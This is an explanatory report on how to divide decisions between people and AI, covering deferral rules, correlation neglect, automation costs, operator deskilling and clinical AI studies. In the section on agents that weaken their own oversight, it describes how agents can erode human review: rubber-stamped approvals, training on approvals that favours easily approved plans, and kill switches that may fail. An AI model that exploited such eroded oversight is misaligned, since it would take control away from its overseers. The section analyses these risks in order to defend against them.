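Some organizations cannot automate any decisions because of the law or their own principles. The fact-checking results suggest that they should at least show people the AI's answer, which raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Accuracy was about the same, at 72.5%, with a simpler display that showed only one of three probabilities, standing for likely false, uncertain and likely true.

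An organization in this position can still choose which cases come with advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that makes this choice. For each case, it estimates how often people err with and without the extra information. The reduction in errors is the value of the information, which is negative if the information tends to mislead people. The software shows the information where its value is positive, starting with the highest values if the budget does not cover every such case.

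In two user studies, this did as well as or better than letting people choose when to see an AI's prediction. The advantage varied between tasks, possibly because people were less likely to follow advice they hadn't asked for.

### What can go wrong with the rule

The calculation depends on calibration. If only 95% of the 850 invoices that the software pays on its own were correct, rather than the 99% their scores imply, more than 40 would be wrong, and no clerk would see them. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities are far off.

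Agarwal and colleagues consider calibration a fairly weak requirement, since anyone with past scores and the correct answers can adjust the scores. That is reasonable for invoices but not for refused loans, where no one ever learns the correct answer. Even the accounts office would need to keep checking a random sample of the invoices the software pays.

The rule also treats V(x) as fixed, but people's accuracy can change over a single morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of the healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. Software that relied on the early figure would send them too many cases later on. Mou and colleagues propose basing each deferral partly on whether the expert's recent answers were right. This improved accuracy in simulations, but a hospital often takes months to learn whether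 a diagnosis was right.

Splitting cases between machine and person can change how well people do. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral software tends to pass too many rare cases to people. They set three methods to defer about 10% of chest X-rays each. The methods deferred 38% to 48% of the images in the rarer class, which made up about 3% of the training images.

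They then had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. When half the images were of smooth galaxies, people classified the smooth ones correctly 72% of the time. When nine in ten were smooth, this fell to 62%. The same happened with galaxies that were not smooth. After a long run of identical answers, people seem to have suspected something was wrong and switched to the other answer when they shouldn't have.

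Nobody had told these participants what mix of cases to expect. In the fact-checking experiment, people who didn't see the AI's probability for each statement were told what share of the statements they received were true, and their accuracy came close to the prediction. Pesenti and colleagues recommend telling people what sort of cases reach them, a precaution that takes little effort.

It is unclear how far the fact-checking result applies to other work. The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task. Specialists may know more than the machine about a wider range of cases, and if so, they should handle more of them. They may also make different mistakes, since radiologists in an earlier experiment distrusted the AI more than they overrated themselves. Many jobs also involve choosing among more than two answers. The method extends to these in principle, but V then depends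 on the probability of every possible answer, so measuring V takes far more data.

### Delegates whose choices nobody reviews

In learning to defer, the machine passes cases to a person, but with an AI agent that shops or books flights, the person usually chooses what to hand over and does not review each of the agent's choices. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) show in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* that when people delegate this way, the most accurate agent is not always the best one to delegate to.

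Their numerical example is easier to follow as a story about shopping. A user makes four kinds of purchase, and the most that each is worth paying depends on the state of the market:

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase A | £8 | £0 | £40 | £0 |
| Purchase B | £0 | £8 | £40 | £0 |
| Purchase C | £40 | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| Purchase D | £8 | £0 | £40 | £0 |

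Only the user knows the kind of purchase, and only the agent knows the state of the market. All 16 combinations are equally likely, and the penalty for a mistake is the square of the error in pounds.

Without the agent, the user's best choice is the average of each row. That is £40 for purchase C, which is always right, and £12 for the others, which is often badly wrong. The most accurate agent would choose the average of each column: £14, £12, £40 and £10. The user would do best to hand over A, B and D and keep C, which would give the two together an average cost of 54.5.

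But this agent's prices take purchase C into account, even though the user never gives it that purchase. If the designer leaves C out, the averages become £5.33, £2.67, £40 and £0, and the average cost for the two together falls to 5.3. The redesigned agent would do worse than the original if it had to handle everything, with an average cost of 268 compared with 202.

The better design is better only if the user can tell purchase C from the others. A user who can't would hand over every purchase, and the original agent would then be better. A firm that advertises its agent's accuracy across all purchases therefore leaves out something buyers need to know.

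This result is mathematical, and Greenwood and colleagues have not tested it on real users. They assume that the user knows where the agent does better, perhaps from experience. This is a strong assumption when nobody reviews the agent's choices, because the user learns of a mistake only from its consequences and may never notice that a purchase was overpriced. Finding the best design is also computationally hard in general. A designer can instead keep adjusting the agent to suit the cases that users hand over, which often works well in simulations but can fail to reach the best design.

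### What a better machine leaves for people

The best division also changes as the machine improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. They kept the V(x) they had measured in 2024 and ran the newer model, with web search, on 5,000 of the statements.

Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. Under the best split, the share of statements that go to people falls from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9% with Sol, and the gain over full automation falls from an estimated 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. People are barely better than Sol on most of the statements they keep.

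The split produces one extra correct answer for about every 20 statements that people check with GPT-4o, and about every 35 with Sol. At 47 seconds each, 35 checks take nearly half an hour, which might be worthwhile for a newspaper facing a libel suit but probably not for a website sorting trivia. If people decided every case, even with Sol's probability shown to them, they would be right an estimated 83.0% of the time, 3.4 points less than Sol alone.

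These projections assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. They also depend on the database's labels, some of which are wrong. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's supposed errors and found that the label was incorrect or ambiguous in 12. The sample is small, but it suggests that Sol's accuracy is higher than 86.4%. Bad labels also distort the calibration by making Sol's confident answers look less reliable than they are. Some statements that Sol could have settled may therefore have gone to people, in which case 13.9% is too high.

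## The view that whole tasks should be automated once the machine does better

On this view, once a machine does a task better on average than people do, the employer should automate the whole task and stop reviewing individual cases. If people improve on the machine in only a few cases, there may be little reason for them to decide any. People would still choose the system, check samples of its work and deal with complaints, and the manager who approved it would answer for its mistakes. The machine doesn't have to be perfect. A driverless car that crashes less often than human drivers still crashes sometimes, but letting a passenger grab the wheel might make it crash more.

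### What a reviewer costs

A reviewer costs money and delays every case, including those the machine got right. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that review is especially hard to justify for general-purpose AI. A person can easily judge whether a narrow tool's risk score makes sense in context. But when a language model summarizes a long case file, it replaces the person's own analysis. Checking the summary properly means going back to the file, so an organization can't count on both saving time and having human judgement as a safeguard.

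Reviewers also replace right answers with wrong ones. Some of the best evidence comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a city where an algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct and recommended release or detention. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones.

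The researchers estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen which defendants to release, at each judge's release rate. Defendants' actual misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seem to have paid more attention to relevant facts that it didn't consider, such as substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges reacted more to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious felony while on release, they released fewer of the next, unrelated defendants.

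A court that could identify its better judges might therefore let only them override the machine. Identifying them would be hard, since the two groups had similar experience and political leanings. The better group was also only about six people, 10% of the 62 judges in the study (*Man and machine*, 2026).

### What the machine's answer adds, and what people lose by misusing it

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a mathematical account of why seeing an AI's answer can make people less accurate, even though they are free to ignore it. The effect of showing a person the AI's answer is the difference between two quantities:

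improvement = value the answer adds − penalty for using it badly

The value added is how much the person's average error would fall if they used the AI's answer perfectly. The formula is v(A | H) = v(H, A) − v(H), where H is what the person knows, A is the AI's answer, and v is the reduction in average error that a given set of information makes possible. The penalty is how far the person's actual decisions fall short of perfect use. If the penalty is larger than the value added, the person would have done better alone.

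An AI's accuracy alone is a poor measure of the value it adds. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag it from independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI relies mostly on the same X-ray as an expert, it may add almost nothing, however accurate it is.

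### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues define the information overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the AI relies on four clues and the person knows three of them, λ is 0.75.

Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they partly rest on the same evidence, which counts the shared evidence twice. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found in experiments that many people do this. People and machines often rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, so the mistake is easy to make with AI.

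Suppose an estate agent values a house at £310,000, the average of two recent sales of similar houses at £320,000 and £300,000. An AI values the house at £320,000 because its data include only the £320,000 sale. Its answer gives her no new information, but if she treats it as a third sale, her estimate rises to £313,333.

Counting one sale twice makes her less accurate on average. Suppose every sale is an equally reliable guide to the price, and relying on just one gives an average squared error of 1. Averaging two independent sales reduces the error to 1/2. If she counts one of the two twice, their weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the error is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, which is 11% higher than if she had ignored the AI. If the AI's sale had been new to her, averaging all three would have reduced the error to 1/3.

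An AI can make a person less accurate even when it has information she lacks. Suppose she knows of ten sales and the AI has data on four, three of which are among her ten. Her error is 0.100 on her own. With the AI's data, it falls to 0.091 if she gives all 11 sales equal weight, but rises to 0.102 if she counts the three shared sales twice.

### Three patterns as the machine improves

The same calculation works for any amount of evidence. Let τ_H be the amount of evidence the person has and τ_A the amount the AI has, which in the example are numbers of sales. Let τ_0 be what anyone would know beforehand, such as the usual price of a house in that town. The average squared errors are:

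- Person alone: 1 / (τ_0 + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ_0 + τ_A)
- Person who sees the AI's answer and neglects the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

In the last formula, 1/T would be the error if all the evidence were independent, and the rest is the error added by the overlap. For the agent with two sales, τ_0 is 0, τ_H is 2, τ_A is 1 and λ is 1, which gives 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, as before.

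The arrangement with the lowest error depends on the overlap and the AI's strength. The table covers the case where the person's evidence is worth as much as what anyone would know beforehand (τ_H = τ_0).

| Overlap | Example | Best arrangement as the AI's evidence grows |
|---|---|---|
| Low (λ below 0.5) | λ = 0.45 | Person with AI, until the AI has 1.55 times the person's evidence; then AI alone |
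| Intermediate (λ from 0.5 to 0.75) | λ = 0.67 | Person alone, until the AI has 0.68 times the person's evidence; then person with AI, up to 1.10 times; then AI alone |
| High (λ above 0.75) | λ = 0.85 | Person alone, until the AI has as much evidence as the person; then AI alone |

When overlap is low, even a weak AI helps, because most of its evidence is new to the person. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI adds too little to make up for the double counting, so the employer should not show its answers until it improves. When overlap is high, the person and the AI together never do better than the better of the two alone. The boundary between intermediate and high overlap is 0.5 + τ_H / (2(τ_0 + τ_H)), which is higher for people who know much more than the general background.

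The AI alone eventually does best in all three patterns. Amin and colleagues assume that a better AI draws more evidence from the same pool, which leaves the overlap roughly constant. If the estate agent knows 30% of the sales in a public register, she will know about 30% of a random sample of any size that the AI takes from it. But a larger sample includes more of the sales she knows, so she has less to add. If she keeps combining her judgment with the AI's as before, her errors in combining them eventually outweigh her contribution.

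If she combined her own information with the AI's answer correctly, the two together would always be at least as accurate as the AI alone, because she would work out what the answer added to what she knew and give it the right weight. Automation is therefore inevitable in this model only if people don't get better at using AI.

### Testing the model on exam questions

Later in the year, the same researchers tested a version of the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They used data on 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then again after seeing a response from one of two AI models.

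Workers were right 61.2% of the time when working alone and 82.4% with an AI. Those who saw GPT-4o's responses reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Those who saw responses from Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller, weaker model, reached 79.5%, about the same as the 78.7% it scored alone. As the theory predicts, removing the person improved accuracy only with the stronger AI.

Distrust seems to have been a bigger problem than double counting, since workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out workers ignoring the overlap completely.

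Distrust protects people from double counting. In this version of the model, someone who neglects the overlap and gives the AI 28% of the proper weight does worse than they would alone only if the overlap exceeds about 86%. But distrust also leads people to underuse good advice. Even with no overlap, that person would do worse than the AI alone once the AI had more than about 2.3 times their evidence.

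Kong and colleagues then simulated a statistical rule that picked the answer more likely to be right whenever a worker and the AI disagreed. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and accuracy rose to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers, who could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong. Telling people to trust AI more would therefore help only if the AI was good.

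People's use of AI can change with experience. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. These rates alone can't show whether they learned when to trust the software or stopped checking it so carefully.

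### When the last few cases cost too much to automate

Amin and colleagues compare accuracy but not cost. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, consider a firm that only wants to finish a task at the usual standard as cheaply as possible. They argue that such a firm would often automate only part of the task, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the one before.

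In their model, a task done with AI costs

[δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × W + κ

where W is what the task costs when people do all of it, δ is the share of the work that the AI could do in principle, and κ is the cost of building and running the AI. The labour-substitution ratio, r, is the share of people's time on that part of the work that the AI saves:

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req), up to a maximum of 1

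Each H is an amount of uncertainty, which can be measured in yes-or-no questions. H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the case, H_AI is what remains after the AI has looked, and H_req is what remains when a worker does the job to the usual standard. Suppose an inspector sorts parts into eight equally common types, which takes three yes-or-no questions. The AI narrows each part down to two equally likely types, leaving one question. If the inspector's usual errors leave half a question of uncertainty, r is (3 − 1) / (3 − 0.5), or 80%.

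If the inspector costs £100,000 a year and δ is 1, this AI saves £80,000. Suppose it costs £30,000 a year, while one good enough to replace the inspector entirely costs £90,000. The total cost is then £50,000 with partial automation, £90,000 with full automation and £100,000 with none.

Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 set-ups to find out how quickly the cost of accuracy rises. For a task with two possible answers, they estimate that a small system would save 80% of the labour, and that a system with four times the data, five times the training steps and 20 times the model size would save 91%. For a task with 500 possible answers, the same increase would raise the saving from 35% to 75%, so the larger system is much more worthwhile for that task.

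They applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the American economy, from inspecting luggage to identifying animals. A survey of 3,778 people familiar with the work supplied the usual error rates. GPT-4o estimated how complex each task was, and five researchers checked its answers. The table shows how much of the visual work, measured by labour cost, would be profitable to automate.

| Who shares each AI system | Through partial automation | Through full automation | Total |
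|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in one firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| The whole American economy | 3.8% | 95.8% | 99.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest choice even in the long run, but their estimates support this only when each firm has to build its own system. When many firms share one, the cost to each is so low that full automation is nearly always cheaper. They treat economy-wide sharing as an upper limit and note that shared systems for particular industries are still uncommon. But a few companies already sell the same language models to everyone, so the estimates for shared systems may be the better guide for work that those models can do.

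The model also assumes that a person can continue exactly where the AI stopped, without being misled by its answer or spending time checking it. The model may therefore overstate the benefits of partial automation. But it also leaves out any advantage the AI has over people in accuracy, which is the main reason to automate on this view.

### Rare disasters, changing conditions and the right to a person

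Neither model accounts well for rare catastrophic errors. Amin and colleagues assume that errors follow a bell curve, which makes enormous ones almost impossible, and Li and colleagues count mistakes without weighing how bad each one is. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) argues that the chance of a failure alone matters less than people assume, because harm also depends on whether anything stops the failure from taking effect.

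Suppose a clerk who reviews a firm's payments makes ten mistaken overrides a month at £200 each, which costs the firm £24,000 a year. Once every ten years, she also stops a fraudulent payment of £500,000 that the software would have made, which saves £50,000 a year on average. She is worth employing if she costs less than £26,000 a year. An experiment with a few dozen ordinary invoices would almost certainly record only her mistakes. Supporters of automation can reply that the firm could have the software hold every payment above a certain size, which is cheaper than having her review them all. That works if someone has foreseen the kind of disaster the rule needs to prevent.

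Conditions can also change after a firm automates a task. Li and colleagues include the cost of keeping the AI up to date, but not the cost of its mistakes before anyone notices it needs updating. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) warns that by then the firm may have nobody left who can do the work well enough to find the fault. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this problem will grow, because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it. Firms are then tempted to skip the checks, which lets hidden risks build up.

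A person may also have a right to a human decision, however accurate the machine is. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* explains that European data-protection law lets people refuse a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it may affect them significantly. The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that this helps them, arguing in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) describes his alternative, a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

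Huq's proposal would satisfy someone who wants a human decision because they expect it to be more accurate, but not someone who wants to put their case to a person who can understand it and respond. The European rule doesn't guarantee that kind of hearing either, because it comes with no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human review, according to Tech Policy Press.

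## The view that comparing abilities is the wrong way to divide work

The arguments for keeping a human decision-maker, splitting the cases and automating the whole task all rely on measurements of how well people and machines do the work. Some critics think these measurements can't settle how to divide the work, because the division changes how well people do their share. A clerk who reliably spots bad invoices when she handles all of them may be less reliable after two years of handling only a few.

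### Designing people out

The criticism began as an attack on the Fitts list, the 1951 comparison of what people and machines do better. Writing in 1963, Jordan accepted that the facts in every version of the list were correct, as de Winter and Dodou report, but he objected to the comparison itself. It requires a designer to describe a person's work in terms that also fit a machine, such as speed or consistency, and engineers can then usually build a machine that does better on those measures. Designers who rely on the comparison will therefore try to "design the man out of the system". Jordan wanted them to treat people and machines as complementary instead.

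Fitts had made a similar point a year earlier. He wrote that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a device that performs it at least as well. By this reasoning, the functions that only people can perform are those psychologists don't yet understand. He also called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with judgement and with reasoning from cases to rules, which nobody in 1951 could describe mechanically. Machine learning has weakened this reply because it needs no such description. But someone who favours full automation could accept Jordan's whole argument and be glad to design people out of the work. His objection matters most when people still have something to do after automation, as they usually do.

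### What the designer leaves over

Under the leftover principle, designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. These leftovers include tasks too rare or too cheap to be worth automating, and tasks too complicated or irregular to automate well. Designers don't choose them to suit a person or to fit together as a job. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, calls the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks", which designers may have given little thought to supporting.

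Suppose a firm's software pays 850 of its 1,000 monthly invoices and leaves a clerk the 150 difficult ones. If an easy invoice takes her one minute and a difficult one takes six, her month's work falls from 1,750 minutes to 900. The software pays 85% of the invoices but saves only about half of her time. She now sees only difficult invoices, and not the ordinary ones from which she learned what each supplier usually charges.

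### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants where automatic controls run the process while an operator monitors them and takes over if something goes wrong. She argued that the more advanced the controls are, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Yet the same controls take away the practice the operator needs to make that contribution.

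An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level by hand with few adjustments. A beginner overshoots and then overcorrects, so the process swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated process may now control it like a beginner. When the readings start to swing, he can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own corrections. He also usually has to take over because something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal running.

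Knowledge also fades without use, and people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency may have to act at once.

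Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't monitor a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check a computer that the firm installed because it makes these decisions better than he does. He can't follow its calculations as they happen, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. That judgement is a poor test of the computer's answers if the firm automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough.

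The job also gives the operator a lot of responsibility but no chance to acquire or keep the abilities it requires. That seems a good reason to hold the job's designers answerable, as well as the operator, when he fails.

### Automation changes the work that remains

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, extend the criticism to any method that assigns tasks by asking whether people or machines are better at each. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Such methods are based on the assumption that automating a task only removes it from a person's job. For example, if a job consists of reading invoices and deciding on them, and software takes over the reading, only the deciding should be left.

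In the accounts office, the clerk would decide from a summary, without the details she used to notice while reading. She would have new work, such as checking for misread account numbers and explaining to a supplier why the software held a payment. If a manager had measured her accuracy before the change, that measurement would be of her old job. Dekker and Woods therefore want designers to ask how people and machines can get along together. That question is harder to answer with a number, but it draws attention to problems that a comparison of accuracy would miss.

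### Performance when the automation fails

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should help while it works and hurt when it fails. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two co-authors tested this by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if the machine did more at a given stage of the task or took over later stages.

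For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance improves with every step up in automation, −1 if it worsens with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. The average was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (nine experiments). People's awareness of what was going on also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29, 11 experiments).

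The trade-off was steepest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlations were +0.68 for normal running and −0.90 after a failure, though the second figure seems to rest on only two of them. Onnasch and her co-authors found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. They recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a failure would be serious.

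Ranks show the direction of an effect but not its size, so an employer can't use these results to predict how much worse people will do. Also, most of the participants were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning gave expert operators realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this was not a proper test of the trade-off, which they call the "lumberjack effect" because a taller tree falls further. For now, the evidence for the trade-off is better in laboratory tasks than in skilled professional work.

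These experiments also say little about skills that fade over months or years. For that, researchers need to follow people at work.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

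In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

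| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The AI looks helpful compared with unaided examinations from the same months, but not compared with those from before it was introduced. If the doctors really had become worse at working unaided, the first comparison would overstate the AI's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in some earlier randomized trials.

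The main objection is that nobody assigned patients at random to the periods before and after. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both and still found a fall, but the later patients may have differed in ways they couldn't adjust for. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may also have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to settle this.

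The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so the fall may have been mostly in less dangerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation. It found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

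Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and it would be surprising if they lost much skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. The cause affects the remedy, because practice can restore a lost skill but may do little for someone who has stopped looking carefully.

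### Agents that weaken their own oversight

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps towards a goal with little direction. They sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The user of an agent has to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe. The record of those steps grows faster than anyone can read it. After many requests for approval, people stop paying attention to what they are approving. They also become less able to recognize a bad step even when they do look, because the agent does the work that would have kept their knowledge fresh.

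Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that Bainbridge didn't consider. Developers often treat a user's approval as evidence that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve short, confident plans, training will favour such plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This feedback loop is plausible, but it is a prediction. Some of the evidence that using AI weakens people's thinking is preliminary, such as users' own reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing.

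*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency measures such as a kill switch or a rollback might also fail with agents that act at superhuman speed, especially if their actions are irreversible.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | People record their own answer before seeing the agent's; the agent waits for a check before a consequential step |
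| Fewer, better-chosen decisions | The agent acts alone within set limits; people review a finished batch of related actions together |
| Monitoring the reviewer | Managers watch for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay as frequent; they plant known errors to see who catches them |
| Training | People regularly do the task without AI and learn to notice when their attention is slipping |
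| Scheduling | Breaks, shifts, and rotation between work with and without AI |
| Job design | Reviewers know the work, don't benefit from approving it, and don't have to meet volume targets |

They recommend combining several of these but acknowledge some drawbacks. Users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. Planting errors could also make reviewers stop trusting the AI, which is why Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert. Telling reviewers that some errors are tests might reduce this problem.

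One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to read, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions while a plan is under way. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but a person whose attention has faded won't read those carefully either.

### Someone still has to choose a division

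Accepting this view doesn't settle whether a person or an AI should approve invoices. De Winter and Dodou argue that theories of complementarity help designers see what to consider but don't tell them whether to automate a particular function. The theories are also hard to test. According to *To automate or not to automate* (2023), scales of automation have a similar weakness because they describe the options without explaining how or why to choose one.

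Employers can still take the critics' concerns into account when they divide work. The 1951 report that contained the Fitts list also warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their skill at flying by hand, and it recommended giving people active roles. An employer can still compare abilities if it measures people after they have worked under the new arrangement for some time. To apply the rule that Agarwal and colleagues derived for splitting cases, for instance, it would use the accuracy of a clerk who has spent a year on the difficult invoices, which may be higher or lower than a newcomer's.

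To preserve operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested that they control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where this is impractical. A crude simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but fast, accurate reactions require practice on a realistic one. She cites research in which simple pictures of a control panel were enough to train people to detect some kinds of fault, but learning to recognize known faults did not prepare them for unknown ones. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies as well.

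There is little direct evidence that practice, rotation or drills preserve skill among people who work with AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend all three but don't test them. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis by Onnasch and her co-authors trained people by letting them experience a failure first, so it can't show whether such drills reduce the harm. The Polish results are mildly discouraging, because the doctors' detection rate fell after the software arrived even though they still did nearly half of their examinations without it. That is far more practice than most employers would offer. But the study had no group that always worked with AI, so the rate might have fallen further without this practice.

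An employer that can't keep people ready to take over should stop relying on them to do so. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She thought failures that unfold within seconds needed an automatic response, and that a plant should not be built if this response couldn't be made reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

An accounts office has more time, and its clerk can practice on the random sample of paid invoices that the office already has to check. Checking 50 a month without seeing the software's answers would give her practice on ordinary invoices and, at a minute each, take less than an hour. Nobody knows whether 50 is enough to preserve her skill, but the firm can include some invoices with known errors and see whether she catches fewer of them over time.

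## In medicine, does seeing the AI's answer help a clinician decide?

Most medical AI advises a clinician, who then decides. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve what the AI produces, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The evidence on whether this improves decisions is mixed. Radiologists in a large experiment did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, but radiologists in a Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI.

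### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Two of the economists behind the fact-checking experiment had earlier run an experiment with professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from past patients of Stanford University's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely, so the set-up resembled their usual job.

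The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and, independently, whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI used only the X-ray. For each possible finding, such as an opacity (a cloudy patch in the lungs), the AI gave a probability, and the radiologists gave their own on a slider. Some radiologists read the same patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.

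Many of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. The specialists had seen the clinical history as well as the X-ray, which puts the AI at a disadvantage and may slightly inflate the measured accuracy of radiologists who had also seen the history.

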